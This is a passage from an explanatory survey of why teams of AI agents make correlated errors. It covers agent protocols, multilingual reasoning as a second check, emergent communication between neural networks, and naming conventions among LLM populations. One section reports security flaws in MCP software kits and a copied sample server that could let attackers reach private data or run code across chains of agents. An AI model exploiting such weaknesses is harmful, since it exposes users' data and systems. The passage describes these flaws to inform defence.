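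"Completed" means only that the agent has finished, so the messages would be just as valid if the route led to the wrong airport. A2A also doesn't define how long a detour the agent should accept when told to "avoid tolls". The planner can't see how the other agent reached its answer, because A2A doesn't require an agent to reveal its model, memory, tools or plan.

### An older language that also fixed meanings

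In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, published a standard with 22 kinds of message, and gave each a formal meaning that compliant agents had to respect. For example, agent i may "inform" agent j of a statement α only if

Bᵢα ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼα ∨ Uifⱼα)

The first part means that i believes α. The second means that i does not think j already has a firm or tentative view on whether α is true. The intended effect is Bⱼα, that j believes α too. FIPA also had a standard way for one agent to correct another. If j already believes something that i considers false, i can send a "disconfirm" message, which *ACL & Protocols* defines as informing the receiver that the statement is false.

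Even so, the definition of "inform" requires only that the sender be sincere. An agent can comply while passing on a false belief, and a receiver with the same false belief would have no reason to object.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025) argues that FIPA's standards never reached the scale of the open web partly because the agents of the time couldn't reason well enough to make the complexity worthwhile. Language models can interpret ordinary text, so newer protocols leave most of the work of interpreting messages to them.

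Sharing a model matters more when the protocol does little to help agents catch misunderstandings. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols and found that most offer little support for clarifying a request or verifying that two agents understand it the same way. Its example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts. An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for input, but only if its model detects the ambiguity. If the booking agent and its checker run on a model that usually defaults to Illinois, the checker may approve the wrong ticket.

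### Changing the protocol but not the agents

A message format doesn't change a model's training or weights, so it is unlikely to make two models reason alike. Models also don't need a common protocol to make the same mistakes. The models Kim and colleagues compared on public leaderboards often chose the same wrong answers without exchanging any messages. The protocol can affect the text a model reads, and Taraghi and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording or format can change a model's output considerably. But it isn't clear why this would lead different models to the same wrong answer.

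The obvious test is to give the same agents the same questions under several protocols and compare how strongly their errors correlate. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It compared four protocols (A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora) using the same model, prompts and workflow. On questions about documents, teams using A2A completed an average of 9.29 tasks, compared with 5.25 for ACP. In another test, the researchers repeatedly shut down three of eight agents. After recovery, A2A teams found answers at 99% of their earlier rate, compared with 81% for Agora.

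The choice of protocol can therefore affect a team's performance even when its model stays the same. Du, Su and colleagues attribute A2A's lead on the document questions to its lightweight messages, which suit agents that take turns. However, they measured the success of whole teams, not which agents made which mistakes, so their results can't show whether any protocol made errors more correlated.

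*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared MCP and A2A in 450 runs with one Claude model. On complex questions, the A2A system used about a third as many tokens as the MCP system. But the MCP system had one agent and the A2A system had a coordinator with four specialists, so the systems differed in more than their protocol. A check of the figures in the answers found no mistakes in any run, so there were no errors to test for correlation.

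The claim that a common protocol leads agents to make similar errors is therefore untested. A protocol could still have this effect indirectly, through faults in shared software, information that the format leaves out, or easier connections that let mistakes spread further.

### Faults in shared software

Most developers build on official kits instead of writing protocol software from scratch, so a weakness in a kit can affect everyone who uses it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that in April 2026 the security company Ox Security warned of a design weakness in MCP's official kits that could give attackers access to private data and systems. The weakness was present in the kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, so writing servers in different programming languages gave no protection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model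 Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that up to 200,000 servers were at risk and that Anthropic declined to change the protocol, calling the behaviour "expected".

Copied example code can also spread a fault. Trend Micro found a security flaw in a sample MCP server that Anthropic had published for connecting to databases. By the time Anthropic archived the code in May 2025, developers had copied it more than 5,000 times, although it was labeled as not for production use.

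These are security weaknesses rather than mistakes in reasoning, but they can make many agents fail together whatever models they run on. For ordinary faults, Taraghi and colleagues provide the best evidence. They studied 407 problem reports from projects that offer MCP servers and sorted the faults by where they arose:

| Where the fault arose | Share |
|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 32% |
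| Between the server and the host | 29% |
| In the server's own set-up | 27% |
| In the documentation | 7% |
| In general programming | 5% |

Many of these faults stop a server from starting or connecting, so users are likely to notice them. A fault that returns a plausible but wrong result is more dangerous for a team of checkers. Five of the reports described tools that recorded an operation as successful when it did not have the intended effect, and two described information leaking from one session into another. Such faults may be more common than the reports indicate, because people can only report what they notice.

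The study left out faults in the official kits, so it can't show how often one fault affects all their users at once. But a fault in a single server can mislead every agent that relies on it. If the server returns wrong figures without an error, agents on unrelated models that use it to check a report may all approve the same mistake. To catch it, they need a second source of data rather than another model.

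### What the formats leave out

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether protocols support group decisions. They read the specifications of five protocols and looked for six features:

| Feature | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Structured argument | Absent | Absent | Partial |
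| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping a record of dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Referring a decision to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A tamper-evident record | Partial | Absent | Absent |

The other two protocols, ANP and a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, also lacked voting, dissent and referral to a person.

Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with five agents that must decide whether a system meets a company's rules. A security reviewer objects that there is no evidence that the system encrypts stored data. The agents then vote, with every vote hidden until all are in, and the decision goes to a manager if average confidence is below 0.6. Existing protocols can carry all these messages, but only as content with no standard meaning, so the protocols themselves can't keep the votes hidden, preserve the objection or alert the manager.

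Each of these features would help with a problem from the debate experiments. Hidden votes would keep agents from following one another, and a record of dissent would show whether a unanimous verdict had started out split. Developers can add such features themselves. A2A has a formal way to define extensions, though Kang and Diponegoro knew of none for group decisions when they assessed the protocols in June 2026.

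A2A also has no dedicated field for an agent's confidence or sources. An agent can include them in its answer, but another agent that receives only "the system complies" has little to check. In Li and colleagues' study, groups did far better on hidden-profile tasks when every agent stated all its facts first. A protocol that required agents to include their evidence might have a similar effect.

More detailed messages could also spread errors. Agents in the debate experiments responded to their peers' reasoning, so a wrong but persuasive argument could mislead them. A checker can avoid this under any protocol by solving the problem before reading the other agent's work.

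### How far a wrong answer travels

Before A2A, developers often had to write separate software to connect each pair of agents. Connecting 20 agents directly to one another could take 190 such links (20 × 19 / 2). With a common protocol, each agent needs only one implementation, but a mistake can also spread to more agents.

Suppose agent A gives agent B a wrong delivery date, and B uses it in a schedule without checking it. Agent C then asks both for the date and gets the same wrong answer twice. A2A doesn't require B to reveal where it got its information, so C could mistake the two answers for independent confirmation.

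Mistakes also matter more when agents can act on them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of about 177,000 MCP tools. The study found that the share of tools that could change something outside the agent, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Acharya and Gupta warn that one compromised server can affect a whole chain of agents.

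Cutting the connections between agents would be a poor remedy, though. In an experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents searching for a target did better with any of three communication methods than with none. Agents using one method succeeded in 39% of attempts, while those using another succeeded in 64%. These methods were not standards like A2A, but the results suggest that designers should consider how agents share information as well as how many are connected.

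### Checkers from other companies

A common protocol can also make errors less correlated, because it lets agents from different companies check each other's work. Without one, a company might use several copies of the same model because they are easier to connect. A checker from another model family would usually miss fewer of the first agent's errors than an equally accurate checker from the same family. If A2A makes such a checker easy enough to connect, agents that share a protocol could catch more of each other's mistakes than agents that don't.

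There is little evidence yet that companies use it this way. The Agentic AI Foundation's examples include phone assistants that pass tasks to apps and shopping agents that deal with merchants' agents. None of the examples involves one agent checking another's answer.

Choosing agents from different companies through A2A also doesn't guarantee that they run on different models. An agent's card can name the organisation that provides it, but A2A doesn't require the provider to reveal the underlying model. Even without access to the models, a customer can send the agents questions with known answers and measure how often they get the same questions wrong.

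## Reasoning in English and in other languages

A protocol such as A2A doesn't set the language of the messages, but the software that connects agents usually makes it English. Most models also work through problems in English. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the trace tends to be in English even when the question is not. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Think rarely reasoned in Chinese about maths problems written in Chinese, whether easy or hard. Some developers prefer reasoning in English. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes agents that reason in English but answer Korean users in Korean, because English traces gave the model more to learn from on tasks with checkable answers.

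Two copies of a model that reason in different languages have the same weights and the same gaps in knowledge. But they may take different steps, so they may get different questions wrong. If their errors do differ, a company could get a useful second opinion from the model it already has.

### What English gains and translation loses

Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. They steered six open models into each language by starting the models' reasoning with a phrase such as "let me think step by step" in that language. The models answered school maths problems from MGSM and expert-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

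Models generally gave more correct answers when they reasoned in English than in other languages. The advantage was larger for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Telugu, and much larger on the science questions than on the school problems. Reasoning in Danish, which has more training text than the Indian languages in the science test, reduced accuracy less.

But reasoning in English also caused errors. In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, and he does the same in return. He writes a page in six minutes, and the problem asks how many hours he spends writing each week. The model QwQ-32B correctly answered 3 hours when it reasoned in Hindi, counting six letters and 30 pages. When it reasoned in English, it misread the Hindi as saying that Mike sent two letters in total,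 and answered 2 hours.

Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for mistranslated or missing information behind QwQ's wrong answers in English. On the school problems, it found such errors in 77% of the wrong answers for low-resource languages (those with little training text) and 30% for high-resource ones. On the science questions, the share ranged from 33% to 44%. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample. GPT-4o-mini also didn't check whether QwQ would have been right in the original language.

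According to *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026), recent studies trace much of the accuracy gap between languages to models misunderstanding the question before they start to reason. Two agents that misread the same Hindi question could therefore make the same mistake, even if one of them reasons in English.

### When agents hand over work in English

A translation error is harder to catch when the next agent sees only the translation. Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026), in *Translating the Translator*, tested this with agents that all ran on Aya-23-8B, a small multilingual model. One agent read a passage and listed the facts relevant to a question, and another answered from those facts alone. In one version, they worked in the language of the passage. In the other, the first agent translated its facts into English, the second answered in English, and a third translated the answer back.

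In one case, the name of the American football player Kony Ealy became "Be Like Eli", and the next agent answered "Eli Manning", a different player. That agent had not seen the passage, so it could not notice the mistake.

The table covers 300 questions in each language. The paper's counts imply the numbers of shared failures:

| Language | Accuracy in that language | Accuracy through English | Questions wrong both ways | Expected if errors were independent |
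|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3% | 42.3% | 107 | 77 |
| Arabic | 43.0% | 26.3% | 154 | 126 |
| Chinese | 51.0% | 23.3% | 128 | 113 |
| Hindi | 44.3% | 13.7% | 153 | 144 |

The correlation between the two versions' errors ranges from 0.17 for Hindi to 0.43 for Arabic. That is fairly low for a single model, but the low correlation did not make the English version more useful as a check. Of the 167 questions that the agents got wrong in Hindi, they got only 14 right through English. Of the 134 they got wrong in Spanish, they got 27 right through English. The errors overlapped less in Hindi largely because translation added so many new ones.

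Both versions used the same list of facts, which probably increased the overlap. The scoring also required the exact wording, so "Sierra Highway" counted as wrong where the answer was "Sierra Freeway". Larger models translate better, so they may lose much less by going through English.

### Seventeen languages and a ceiling

In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has a better chance of finding the right answer by trying a question in several languages than by trying it several times in English. They gave three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters the same questions in 17 languages. For comparison, the models also answered the English questions repeatedly, with different random choices each time, and answered English paraphrases.

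The main measure was Acc@k, the oracle accuracy of k answers from a single model (how often at least one is right). Suppose a model answers four questions in three languages:

| Question | English | French | Korean | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No |

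The model is right on half the questions in each language, and Acc@3 is 75%. If English and French give the same wrong answer to question 3, a majority vote is right on only two questions, no better than English alone. To get three right, someone would have to choose the Korean answer on question 3 but not on question 2. Acc@k is therefore an upper limit that a majority vote may not reach.

On GPQA, a single answer was right about 45% of the time, while at least one of the answers across 17 languages was right about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues report that using several languages beat English-only methods by nearly 10 points in one place and around 8 in another. The advantage appeared with as few as four languages and depended little on which languages they were or whether a person or a machine had translated the questions.

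Some of this may be luck, as with the 15 models on Colombian law, because GPQA questions also have only four options. A model that guesses more in a language it knows poorly will raise Acc@k without knowing anything new. This is plausible, because *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that models' answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

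The errors were also far from independent. With four randomly chosen languages, Qwen2.5-72B was right 41.5% of the time on average, and at least one of the four answers was right on 70.0% of questions. If the errors had been independent and all the questions equally hard, the second figure would have been 88%.

### A test with less room for luck

Lucky guesses are rarer on maths problems without answer options. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpLang*, had Qwen3 models solve such problems 12 times each, either always in English or once in each of 12 other languages. These are the results for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters:

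| Test | Average accuracy, English | Average accuracy, other languages | At least one of 12 right, English | At least one of 12 right, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.2% | 80.3% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| OlymMATH (easier part) | 7.8% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.0% |

Attempts in other languages solved some problems that 12 attempts in English did not, which is better evidence than the GPQA result that models make different errors in different languages. But the numbers are small. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, and the smallest model did slightly worse on AIME in other languages than in English.

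The experiment also stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens. On the two harder tests, the English traces averaged more than 4,000 tokens, so many were probably cut short. Traces in other languages were somewhat shorter, so some of the extra right answers may have come from finishing before the limit. Only about half of the larger model's traces on those tests were in the requested language.

### Choosing among the answers

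Most of the advantage disappeared when Gao and colleagues' 2025 study replaced the ceiling with a majority vote. The table shows averages for randomly chosen sets of four answers to GPQA questions:

| Model | At least one right, English runs | At least one right, four languages | Vote, English runs | Vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
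| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

For all three models, using four languages raised the share of questions with at least one right answer but made the vote slightly less accurate. Gao and colleagues explain that the extra right answers often come from only a few languages, which the others outvote. Adding more languages lowered the vote's accuracy further.

Using the models as judges worked no better. Each model compared its own answers in pairs, and the answer with the most wins became the final one. With this method, answering in several languages beat answering repeatedly in English only for R1-Distill-Llama-70B (60.7% against 57.1%). For Llama-3.1-70B, using several languages did much worse (39.3% against 47.1%).

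The judges often chose answers based on their language instead of their content. Qwen chose English answers 39.3% of the time when they were wrong, but Thai answers only 7.4% of the time when they were right. A correct minority answer in Thai was therefore unlikely to overturn a shared mistake in English.

Voting across languages has worked better on school maths. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) reports that Gemma2-9B solved 90.8% of MGSM problems by voting across 11 languages and 88.0% by voting among ten English answers, though some languages lowered the multilingual vote's accuracy. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compared votes with equal numbers of solutions. Voting across eight languages beat repeated sampling in one language for Qwen2.5 once there were at least 16 solutions, but did slightly worse for Llama 3.1.

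These mixed results would make sense if changing the language mostly adds random errors. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that a model's answers in a weaker language vary more but centre on the same answers it would give in a stronger one. Asking many times in the weaker language and taking the most common answer would then remove the random errors but leave the mistakes the model makes in both languages. If so, switching languages would add little beyond repeated sampling. The maths problems solved only in other languages suggest that this explanation is incomplete, but the evidence is limited.

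### Varied answers and independent errors

It is easier to show that another language makes a model's output more varied. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had four models reason in 15 languages but write all their final answers in English, so that differences in the answers' language would not count as variety. Each model answered each open-ended question 15 times, and another model grouped answers that were essentially the same.

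When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, its 15 answers to a question contained about 4.3 distinct ones on average. Reasoning in Hebrew raised this to 6.2, and using each of the 15 languages once raised it to 6.6. Languages further from English produced more variety. Xu and Zhang measured the distance in three steps:

1. They averaged the model's internal numbers over every token of its reasoning in a language, and then over all questions. This gave one list of numbers for each layer of the network.
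2. At each layer, they took 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that language's list and the English one, the same cosine that Yang and colleagues used to compare agents' answers.
3. They averaged the distances over all layers.

The correlation between this distance and the share of distinct answers was between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the model. This doesn't show that distance causes variety, because a language may be far from English when the model has seen little of it, and that could also make the model's answers more erratic. Ratings of the answers' quality fell by only one or two points out of 100, but they covered relevance and fluency rather than truth.

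The questions had no right answers, so Xu and Zhang measured variety rather than errors. Another result in *ExpLang* also concerns only variety, in this case the number of different ways a model reasoned about a maths problem. Gao and colleagues wrote an English summary of each of Qwen3-32B's 12 traces and grouped the summaries by meaning. Traces in other languages formed 1.9 more groups per problem than English ones on AIME and 2.56 more on OlymMATH.

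The summaries make it less likely that the groups reflect wording alone. But a new incorrect approach counts as much as a new correct one, and two different methods can still give the same wrong answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, giving agents different personas made their answers more varied but barely more accurate.

### Using a second language as a check

Changing the language a model reasons in can add some useful variety to its answers, but this helps mainly on tasks where the right answer can be checked, such as writing a program that has good tests. For a factual question with no such check, a vote across languages may do no better than repeated answers in English, and a judge may favour answers because they are in English.

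Agents lose less accuracy when they reason in a well-resourced language. Every attempt should start from a reliable version of the question rather than from another agent's translation. Switching languages partway through is probably a bad idea. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that Thai reasoning traces that mixed languages were much less accurate, although the model may have mixed languages because the problems were harder.

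Discussion between agents using different languages brings further problems. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) had seven copies of a model solve problems together. The team did worse when each copy used a different language than when they all used English, and nearly all the other agents gave much lower ratings to those working in Quechua and isiZulu. The demonstration was small, and weaker answers may explain some of the low ratings. Still, it is one more reason to collect the agents' answers before they discuss them.

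Changing the programming language reduced shared failures less than changing the model did, but that may not hold for natural languages. Gao and colleagues did not test whether using a second natural language helps catch more errors than using a second model.

Developers may also reduce the differences between languages as they improve their models. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for giving the same answer in every language. The training made the model more accurate, especially in its weaker languages. If the remaining errors become the same in every language, asking again in Korean will be a less useful check on an answer in English.

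## Neural networks that invent their own code

Neural networks can develop a code from scratch if researchers train them together on a task that requires communication. Researchers call this emergent communication. Their experiments examine whether two agents still represent the world accurately when training rewards them for understanding each other. This is hard to study in finished language models.

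### The referential game

Most of these experiments use a referential game. In a version that Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni introduced in 2017, each round has four steps:

1. Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, get the same two pictures, for example of a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender knows which one is the target.
2. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed set, say number 37 out of 100.
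3. The receiver gets the symbol and the two pictures in random order, and picks a picture.
4. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get nothing.

The symbols have no meaning at first. After each batch of rounds, the training program adjusts both networks' weights to make successful choices more likely, and the symbols gradually become useful. Symbol 37 might come to mean "animal", or it might mean "the brighter of the two". The reward is the same for either meaning, as long as both networks use the symbol in the same way.

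### Comparing what two networks represent

To find out what the networks have learned, researchers can compare their internal representations of the same pictures. Each representation is a list of numbers, but the fifth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another's. Researchers can get around this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares which pictures each network represents as similar.

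Suppose there are three pictures, two of avocados and one of a telephone. They form three pairs. For each pair, we calculate how similar the two representations are, using the cosine of the angle between them:

| Pair of pictures | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado 1 and avocado 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Avocado 1 and telephone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avocado 2 and telephone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

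We then rank the pairs in each column from most to least similar. The input ranks them 1, 2, 3, while the sender and the receiver both rank them 3, 1, 2. The score is the rank correlation between two columns. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Between sender and receiver, every d is 0, so the score is 1. Between sender and input, the differences are 2, 1 and 1, so the score is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The two networks rank the pairs of pictures by similarity in the same order, but both represent an avocado as more similar to a telephone than to another avocado.

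### Close to each other and far from the picture

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, applied this method to the 2017 game. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object, which a separate vision network had already converted into lists of numbers. They trained 100 pairs of networks, each from a different random start, and counted a pair as successful if it earned at least 80% of the possible reward. They also trained 100 pairs on a harder game, in which the sender and receiver get different photographs of the same two kinds of object:

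| Game | Outcome | Pairs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the first game, the successful pairs came to match each other almost perfectly but matched the input only loosely. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected training to bring the networks closer to the input as well as to each other. The pairs that failed to communicate stayed closer to the input, but there were only four of them, and in the second game the failed pairs were slightly further from the input than the successful ones. The data therefore don't show that networks have to drift from the input to communicate.

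In one example from the study, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. In another, a cabin in a field and a telephone had almost nothing in common in the input (0.02), but were nearly identical in both networks (0.94 and 0.95).

The input is the output of a vision network, so a score of 0.33 measures distance from that network's representation and not directly from the world. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore ran a more direct test, replacing the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects. The best pair from the first game still picked the right target 95% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. The best pair from the second game did better on noise (87%) than on new photographs in the game it had trained for (83%).

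When the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The networks seem to have compared the two inputs on some low-level property and used the symbol to indicate which had more of it, rather than to name a kind of object.

None of this is an error in the game, since the networks only had to tell two pictures apart. It becomes a problem if someone treats their agreement as evidence about anything else. Suppose a company trained two warehouse robots this way, and one signals to the other which part to pick up. The second would nearly always take the part the first one signaled. But if the first had misclassified a cracked part as sound, nothing in its training would lead the second to reject it, so their agreement would show that the signal was received correctly but not that the part was sound.

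### How much of the picture survives

These codes succeed on noise, but they may still carry information about real pictures. To measure how much, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, trained a sender and receiver on photographs of everyday scenes, with messages of eight symbols. They then trained an image generator to reconstruct each photograph from its message alone, and compared the result with the original.

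Reconstructions from the invented code averaged 0.247 on a scale where identical pictures score 1, compared with 0.022 for random symbols and 0.438 for captions written by people. The code therefore carried visual information, though less than the human captions. The comparison favours the captions, because the generator had already learned to produce pictures from English.

Omoto and Taniguchi also explain why success in the game is a poor measure of what a message contains. The receiver's accuracy depends on how many other pictures it has to choose from and how similar they are to the target, so the same code can get very different scores with different sets of pictures.

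### A penalty for drifting

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a much newer vision network and messages of several symbols. Again, the networks' representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the input, and the networks could communicate about noise.

The researchers then added a penalty to the training. With RSA for the similarity score, and s, l and i for the sender, the receiver (or listener) and the input, the penalty is

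(1 − RSA_sl) + (1 − RSA_si) + (1 − RSA_li)

For Bouchacourt and Baroni's successful pairs in the first game, the sum would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36. Nearly all of it comes from the two networks' distances to the input. The first term alone would not have shown this, because two networks can match each other perfectly even if neither matches the pictures well.

With the penalty, both networks stayed close to the input and communicated just as well as before, so a working code does not require drift. The networks drifted because the original reward did not penalize it.

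But keeping the representations close to the input did not fully solve the problem. The networks with the penalty still did better than chance on noise. The penalty also did not improve their performance on difficult pairs of pictures, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. A message can distinguish these only if it conveys how the objects relate to each other. The penalty kept that information in the networks, but the training did not make them use it in their messages.

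Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a problem with a popular measure of a code's quality, which checks whether similar pictures get similar messages. Without the penalty, this measure had a correlation of 0.84 with how closely the two networks matched each other. A code can therefore look well organised when the networks have mainly adapted to each other.

### Networks of different design

In these experiments, both networks started from the same vision network's output. Partners that process pictures differently might find it harder to settle on a private code. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues tested seven vision networks that differed in design, training data or training method (*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, 2023). They kept the vision networks' weights fixed and trained only small added layers that wrote and read messages.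 Each message was a list of 16 or 64 numbers, somewhat like the internal states that some language models now send each other. The receiver had to use it to find the target among 64 pictures.

The table shows accuracy with the longer messages, where guessing would be right 1.6% of the time:

| Test | Pairs with the same vision network | Pairs with different vision networks | All seven trained together |
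|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of familiar kinds of object | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Faces of celebrities | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |

Different networks could develop a common code about as easily as identical ones, and all seven could use a single code. When Mahaut and colleagues added a network that had played no part in developing a code and trained only its message layers, it always reached at least 90% accuracy with the longer messages. This took less training than developing a new code for the whole group. Networks can therefore share a code without being the same model, and an outside network can join later as a checker.

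Mixed pairs did worse on unfamiliar objects and much worse on faces. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that networks with different designs are less likely to converge on the fine visual details that distinguish faces. If so, a mixed pair's code leaves out some information that a pair of identical networks would pass on.

No pair could communicate about noise, even with identical vision networks, so differences between the partners can't be what prevented the kind of code that Bouchacourt and Baroni found. The number of pictures in the game may be a better explanation, because a receiver can choose between two pictures by knowing only which has more of some property, but needs more information to choose among 64. The noise tests may also differ, since Mahaut and colleagues' noise passed through a vision network with fixed weights, which may have made all of it look much the same.

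The code also seemed to refer to recognisable things. For one mixed pair, the researchers broke the messages into features and looked at the pictures that best matched each one. One feature matched pictures of black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including one drawing. In photographs of places, the same feature matched dark objects against snow or tablecloths, so it may have stood for a combination of colours as much as for dogs.

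### The narrower partner sets the subject

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, studied more precisely how differences in perception shape a code. Their pictures showed objects that varied in colour, size and shape. They trained some vision networks to emphasise similarities in colour, some in size, some in shape, and some in all three. A network without this training already had a strong bias towards colour. The sender and receiver then played the game without further changes to their vision networks.

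Ohmer and colleagues measured how much the messages reduced uncertainty about each property of the objects, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When both partners had the same bias, the messages scored 0.87 for the property that both favoured and 0.47 for the others. These pairs still picked the right object more than 91% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. You could not tell from their success rate alone that the messages left out much of what distinguished the objects.

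The sender's bias influenced the code more than the receiver's did. But when a network that represented all three properties well played with an untreated one, their messages were mostly about colour, whichever one was the sender. The more capable network adapted to the narrower one. This could be a problem for teams that mix models so that each will detect what the other misses. If the models learn to communicate through joint training, the one with the broader view may learn to leave out the information its partner lacks.

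In another set of experiments, Ohmer and colleagues let training change the vision networks too. Partners' representations became more alike, and one network's bias spread to the other through the messages. The networks also kept training to recognise the objects, so that their vision would not narrow to what the game required. Playing the game made the untreated networks better at representing the three properties, and their match with the objects' true properties rose from 0.44 to at least 0.52 on average. Joint training can therefore improve how well two agents represent the world if the game rewards relevant distinctions and another task keeps their perception accurate.

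### Slow listeners and larger groups

Human communities with more members tend to develop simpler and more systematic languages. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, looked for the same effect in groups of up to 20 senders and 20 receivers. The senders described objects that each had four properties, rather than pictures, and the receivers had to reconstruct the objects.

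When all the networks learned at the same speed, larger groups did not develop better codes. Rita and colleagues then gave each network its own probability of updating its weights after a round, so that some learned quickly and others slowly. In these groups, going from two senders and two receivers to 20 of each made the code 22% more systematic. It also made the senders' messages more alike and the results more consistent between runs.

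Rita and colleagues argue that slow receivers act as a bottleneck. A receiver that learns quickly can keep up with any code the sender invents, however arbitrary, but with a slow learner the sender has to settle on a few messages that work well, and a systematic code is easier to learn.

A difference in learning speed can discourage arbitrary codes, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. Even the largest mixed groups scored below the best small group that Rita and colleagues found by adjusting the learning speeds of senders and receivers directly. The study measured how consistent and systematic the codes were, but not whether a receiver could notice a sender's mistake.

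### Naming conventions among language models

Language models can also settle on conventions without any change to their weights. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last five rounds and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

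With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by the time each agent had played about 30 times, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters are all equally good, so each should win equally often, but some won far more often than others. This happened even when individual agents had no preference. Copies of Llama 3.1 choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is no different from chance, and 56.3% of the time by their third.

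The bias came from how the model responded to its memory. After an agent picked M while its partner picked Q, and then picked Q while its next partner picked M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of single agents with empty memories would not have revealed this bias.

A few agents that always use a different letter can sometimes change a group's convention. The share of the group needed depends on the model and the letter. It was 2% in one case and 67% in another.

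*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, August 2026) extended the work to pairs of socially loaded words and much larger simulated groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

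Larger groups were also more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72% and groups of a hundred 98%. Groups of a thousand always did. At that size, consulting a second group of the same model would provide no check, because it would reach the same result even if the two groups had never been in contact.

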